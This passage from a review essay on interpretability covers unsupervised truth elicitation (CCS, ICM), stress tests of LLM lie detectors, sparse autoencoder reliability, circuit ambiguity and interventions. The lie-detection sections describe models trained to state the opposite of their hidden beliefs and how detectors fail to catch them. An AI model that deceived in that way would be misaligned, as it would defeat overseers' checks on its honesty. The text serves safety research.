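| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The formula counts each inconsistent pair twice, once in each order. The first two rows are equally logical, but the first scores higher because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless". Unlike CCS, ICM therefore doesn't need labels to find out which side means "true". But the third row has the highest score, since identical labels are easy to predict. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U still left many inconsistencies, so their algorithm also repairs them. It starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, fixes any contradictions, and usually keeps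 the change only if U rises.

The experiments tested Llama 3 models on three main tasks. For CCS, they used labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two readings.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on the provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (questions about common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
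| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The second row is the most interesting here because popular misconceptions are also fairly coherent, so ICM could have found labels that matched what people commonly believe. Instead, its labels mostly matched the truth. In another task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 79.7 percent accuracy, nearly the same as training on correct labels, while people reached about 60 percent. The researchers could measure this only because the bloggers had stated their sex.

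Like CCS, ICM relies on coherence, so it can only recover a concept that the model already has and that the wording of the task elicits. Wen and colleagues asked the model to judge which of two poems was better, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem didn't include mentioning the sun.

Wen and colleagues also made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had mistakes in random places. Models given those labels did worse. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's remaining mistakes are probably consistent with one another, which makes them harder to find by looking for contradictions.

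### Tests with more prominent distractions

The datasets in these studies favoured the methods, because truth was usually the most prominent property, both answers were common, and every question had an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removed these advantages one at a time. It tested CCS, PCA and several other methods, including a substitute for ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly labels examples using the model's previous labels. Earlier work had found the substitute about as accurate as ICM.

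They first gave a Llama model pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added that a professor agreed with a randomly chosen one. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The model presumably represented the professor's opinion more prominently than the punctuation.

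With statements by politicians and others, most methods separated the statements by political leaning, even with a prompt about factual correctness. Only combinations of many PCA directions did better. This is a realistic case of a coherent falsehood, since someone who wanted a fact-checker would have got a classifier of left-wing and right-wing statements.

Unbalanced data caused further problems. The researchers trained methods to detect malicious sequences of computer commands using examples that were 99 or 100 percent safe. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers had an 87 percent chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one with the larger of two models, but only a 67 percent chance with the smaller. No other method exceeded 75 percent. In a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the methods' predictions were roughly as confident for the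 opinions as for the maths.

Attempts to fix this problem have had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes clustering the pairs and subtracting each cluster's average, which should remove a distracting feature that separates the clusters. Canavan and colleagues found that this made no appreciable difference in the test with the professor. Combining many probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only sometimes.

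Canavan and colleagues still used labels to choose the layer for their probes and to decide which side meant "true", so a user without any labels might do worse. They warn that a failure could go unnoticed where these methods would be most useful, because nobody there has correct answers to compare with. Their tests leave out fine-tuning models on the labels, which Wen and colleagues did, and they admit that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic.

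*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' falsehoods, particularly when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers from the same character. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' worry about simulated beliefs, but it doesn't show that every method will fail.

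In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to supply the missing ground truth about beliefs by using 13 models that had learned to say the opposite of what they believed. He verified their hidden beliefs from their written reasoning. When models were prompted to lie, detectors that use activations or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models, but they did much worse on these 13. Only a detector that reads the written reasoning remained strong, with an average accuracy of 82 percent over lies and honest answers. Part of that success comes from Cooney's verification method, which favoured beliefs that appear in written reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

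## Repetition and intervention: testing interpretability findings

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behavior in terms of its internal representations and computations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes several things these explanations refer to, including single units, features spread over many units, and circuits, which are groups of parts that carry out a computation together. A typical finding has the form "the model represents X". A probe can test part of this claim if somebody has already thought of X and labelled examples of it. But some methods generate the candidate features themselves, and nobody has a list of a large model's true features to check them against.

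Without ground truth, researchers judge a feature by whether it makes sense to people, whether it turns up again when they repeat the procedure, and whether changing it changes the model's behaviour.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are a popular method for proposing features. They address the problem that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than they have units. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and only a few features are active for any one input.

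The autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to find these directions. For an activation vector x, it calculates an amount z_j for each feature on a long list. It then rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions d_j in those amounts:

z = f(Wx + b)

rebuilt x = Σ z_j d_j

W and b are learned numbers, and f replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the average of

|x − rebuilt x|² + λ Σ z_j

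The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second discourages using many features at once. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the second term just by stretching the directions. A design called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest amounts.

Suppose a layer has two units and the list contains three directions: (1, 0) for legal text, (0, 1) for French and (0.6, 0.8) for medical text. A French contract produces the vector (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could rebuild it exactly from 1.2 of "legal" and 1.6 of "French", with a penalty of 2.8λ, or from 2 of "medical", which is wrong but has a penalty of only 2λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out a related limit: if two features always occur together, no method based only on rebuilding activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

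In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well autoencoders recover features that the researchers had invented. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, combined about 20 at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on the results, giving each the correct number of features. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs accounted for about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features, with one finding only 3 of the 3,200.

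In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

### Training the autoencoder again

Without a list of true features, we can still check whether training twice produces the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order. They differed only in their random seed.

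The features on each list are in arbitrary order, so an algorithm paired each feature on one list with a partner on the other to maximize the average similarity. Similarity was measured as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that the autoencoder adds back. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by either vector gave the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42 percent of the features met this standard. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, the figure was 30 percent.

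Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, and about 35 percent of the features appeared in only one. If each autoencoder had found a different sample from a longer list of features, and every feature had an independent 42 percent chance of turning up in any other run, only about 1 percent (0.58⁸) of one run's features would be missing from all eight others. The result looks more like a mixture of features that return often and features that hardly ever do. The rare ones might belong to an enormous list or be accidents of a single run, and we can't tell which from the overlap figures.

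We also cannot identify accidental features by looking for ones that lack meaning. Features shared by more runs had better explanations on average, but one unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test.

Overlap fell when the autoencoders had more features and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the λ penalty, an older design, were more repeatable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller λ-penalty autoencoders had found over 90 percent of features in both runs. Greater repeatability doesn't make them more accurate. TopK did best in Korznikov and colleagues' test with invented features, but that test didn't include the λ-penalty design.

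Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses. They could rule out a complete list without ground truth, because the lists from two autoencoders would have matched if both were complete.

Some researchers have tried to make the results more stable. Paulo and Belrose mention that Marks and colleagues improved TopK autoencoders by training two together and forcing them to align. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites the archetypal autoencoder, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 to get stable features from vision models. Stability helps researchers refer to the same feature later. But if training forces two autoencoders to agree, their agreement isn't evidence that they found something in the model. To get that evidence, researchers would have to train a second pair separately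 and compare it with the first.

### Random networks as a baseline

Features can make sense to people even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model described what activated the feature, then used that description to judge whether the words marked in a set of texts were the ones that activated it.

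In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. In the smallest models, the trained networks scored higher than the random ones.

The control suggests that consistent responses to wording are enough, as they probably were for Usama and Chang's untrained networks. An autoencoder can find a feature for the word "percent" in a random network, and the description "the word 'percent'" is correct. It just isn't evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues looked for a better sign by measuring how many different words activated a feature. If p is a word's share of the feature's total activity, the measure is

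entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

A feature that responds only to "percent" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. So the trained networks contained more abstract features, but the average description score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models.

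Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised the autoencoder instead. In one version, every direction d_j had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. This version scored 0.88 for descriptions, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. Its features also worked as well as the normal autoencoder's for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests aren't enough to confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

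That version is less random than it sounds, though, because the directions still have a lot of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value, whereas two random directions in the layer's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variance accounted for fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another, so learning the directions did improve results in those tests. In a test of whether a single feature could identify a given concept, however, fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by chance.

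They present these baselines as a test for future designs, not as a verdict against autoencoders in general. An autoencoder that clearly beat all of them would have stronger evidence in its favor, but a high score alone would not show that its list of features was complete.

### Several explanations of one network

A circuit explanation must state which parts of a network produce its behavior and what each part computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one such explanation fits. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1.

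There are several ways to calculate this. One can work out "A or B" and "A and B", and answer 1 if only the first holds. Or one can work out "A without B" and "B without A", and answer 1 if either holds. Looking at the units may not settle which method a network uses. Suppose that a unit has the following activities:

| Inputs A, B | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

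The unit computes "A or B" if we count activity above 0.3 as "1", and "A and B" if we raise the threshold to 0.7.

Méloux and colleagues removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed the function perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each algorithm.

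The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, which fits Huh and colleagues' suggestion that more tasks leave a network fewer options. All of these networks are tiny compared with a language model. The problem might be milder in large networks, but Méloux and colleagues reply that somebody would have to show why. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

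They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants only to predict or control a network could use any explanation that makes this possible. But a researcher who claims that the network first computes "A or B" has to rule out the other explanations, and choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one.

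### Changing an internal state

An intervention, such as altering the board inside the Othello network, tests whether a model uses the information that a probe or a description picks out. Researchers often use an interchange intervention, which copies part of a state from one run into another. Take a sentence that begins "Ann and Bob met. Bob gave a book to", which a good language model completes with "Ann". One hypothesis is that the model records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then chooses the other one. The test works as follows:

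1. Run the model on "Carl and Dana met. Carl gave a book to", and save the part of the activations that supposedly records the giver's place. Here it should record "first".
2. Run the model on the sentence about Ann and Bob, and replace the same part of its activations with the saved one.
3. Work out what the hypothesis predicts. The names are still Ann and Bob, but the giver is now the first person named, so the model should answer "Bob".

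Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. It measures whether the network behaves like that algorithm, not whether its answers are right. The wolf classifier would score perfectly when tested against the algorithm "if there is snow, answer 'wolf'", even though that algorithm mislabels huskies in snow.

An intervention can also put a network into a state that never arises in normal use. For example, a unit might stay at 0 for every real input but have a strong connection to the output. Setting it to 1 would change the answer, even though the unit plays no part in the network's ordinary answers. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over "dormant pathways" of this kind. Defenders of the disputed method argued that it still let researchers predict and manipulate behaviour, which is a reasonable defence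 if that was the explanation's purpose.

What an intervention shows also depends on the kind of change it makes. Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal, the tendency of a language model to decline a request. In one experiment they added this vector to the activations, so its length affected the result. In another they removed all activity along the same line, so the vector's length was irrelevant. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues argue that they support different claims about what "the refusal direction" is.

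Rescaling a layer affects a probe's weights differently from a change in activations. Suppose we make the layer's second unit ten times as active and have the next layer divide that unit's activation by ten, which leaves the output unchanged. A change of (1, 1) in the old activations becomes (1, 10), but a probe with weights (1, 1) now needs weights (1, 0.1) to give the same readings. The change and the weights used to point in the same direction, and now they point in very different directions. So even when a probe reads a property well, researchers can't tell from the probe alone which way to push the activations to change that property.

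### Mappings that fit any algorithm

An interchange intervention depends on finding the part of the activations that holds, say, the giver's place in the sentence. This part is rarely a single unit, so researchers train a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates, and reverse the map. Most use a linear map that rotates or reflects the space.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for the task perfectly fits any network that meets their assumptions, so the test is uninformative. They assume that the network solves the task, that the possible inputs could in principle be listed, and that different inputs always produce different activation vectors. They also assume that for each output, every layer has a vector that can produce it, and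 that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, a complicated enough map can treat each activation vector as a unique identifier of its input. After a swap, the new coordinates can identify both inputs, and the inverse map can turn them into whatever vector produces the predicted answer. Much of the algorithm is then in the map the researchers trained.

The problem also arose in practice. Sutter and colleagues applied flexible maps to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, and reached 100 percent accuracy on sentences like the one about Ann and Bob. They tested on examples kept out of the map's training, so the map hadn't simply memorised the answers. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. On another task, however, a flexible map's accuracy for one of the algorithms stayed near 50 percent, apparently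 because the map was too small.

These results favour simple maps, which distinguished a trained model from a random one. But testing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which was not true of the black and white discs in Othello. A sensible compromise is to fit maps of increasing complexity to both the trained network and a random one, and report the accuracy of each. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so the complexity required may itself be informative.

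### Whether the parts of a network stand for anything

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede gave a more general warning. He accepts that activation patterns are representations in the functional sense, and that a network as a whole represents its target, since its inputs and outputs stand for things in the world. But he sees no good general reason to think that the individual parts in between also stand for things in the world. He argues that much interpretability work appears to assume "a richer representational status than has yet been established", which makes its conclusions hard to test.

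One of Duede's examples is a network that materials scientists trained to predict the energy change when a compound forms. The researchers saw that activity in the first layer grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential chemistry. Duede objects that this reads chemical concepts into what are, as far as anyone has shown, successive transformations of numbers. He compares the layers to a photograph of a painting of an orchard. The photograph represents the painting, not the orchard, even though information about the orchard may survive in it.

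He adds that retraining a network can change what every unit contributes, so what a unit seems to mean depends heavily on the training run. Paulo and Belrose later found a similar dependence on chance in the autoencoder, even though the language model it was applied to stayed the same.

A defender of interpretability can answer that claims about individual parts don't have to be assumptions, because researchers can test them one at a time. For example, the probes and interventions in the Othello work are good evidence that particular internal states stood for particular squares. I think this answers any blanket doubt about such claims. But Duede's point about the burden of proof still stands, because the Othello researchers could compare their findings with the real board. An interpretation of a feature has much weaker support when it rests only on a plausible description of the texts that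 activate the feature.

Duede also asks why anyone should believe in an internal representation that people couldn't interpret even in principle. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Xeno-Interpretability*. Researchers might reliably locate an internal state, change it and measure the effects without a concept for what it represents. That would be good evidence of a functional representation, which Duede already accepts. It wouldn't show what the state stands for, or that it stands for anything outside the model.

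### Claims and the tests they need

"The model represents X" can mean any of the five claims in this table, and they need different tests.

| Claim | Test | Does the test need ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Information about X is present | A probe reads X correctly for new inputs, and does better than on an untrained network | Yes, labels for X |
| The feature recurs | Researchers repeat the procedure with new seeds or data and match the results | No |
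| The model uses it | Changing the state changes behaviour as predicted, and the same procedure fails on a random network | No, apart from any labels used to find the state |
| It corresponds to something real | The state follows independent measurements of X, even when the usual accompaniments of X are missing | Yes |
| Outputs based on it are correct | Researchers compare the outputs with correct answers under the conditions of use | Yes |

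A 2026 finding by Gurnee and colleagues shows how far apart these claims can be. As Pierucci and colleagues describe it, their method, the Jacobian Lens, identifies patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely later in a language model's output. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these verbalizable representations J-space. (A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, such as how much a word's score would rise for a small increase in a unit's activity.)

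Suppose a model is answering a question about the capital of Australia, and the lens finds a pattern associated with the word "Sydney". The lens selects patterns by their effect on later words, so its findings bear most directly on whether the model uses those patterns. But it measures that effect as a rate of change, which describes only small changes. A stronger test would replace the "Sydney" pattern with the one for "Perth" and check whether the answer changes to Perth, and whether a random change of the same size has the same effect.

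Researchers can test whether the pattern recurs without knowing any facts about Australia. They would have to calculate it again from other texts, and also from separately trained models if they wanted to make a claim about language models in general.

The pattern might still reflect only that the model is about to write a certain word. To show that it carries information about the city, researchers could check whether a probe trained on this pattern recognises passages that describe Sydney without naming it. They could then add passages about people called Sydney to see whether the pattern follows the city or the name. Both checks need someone to label what the passages are about. The pattern could pass all these tests even though the model's answer was wrong, since the capital is Canberra.
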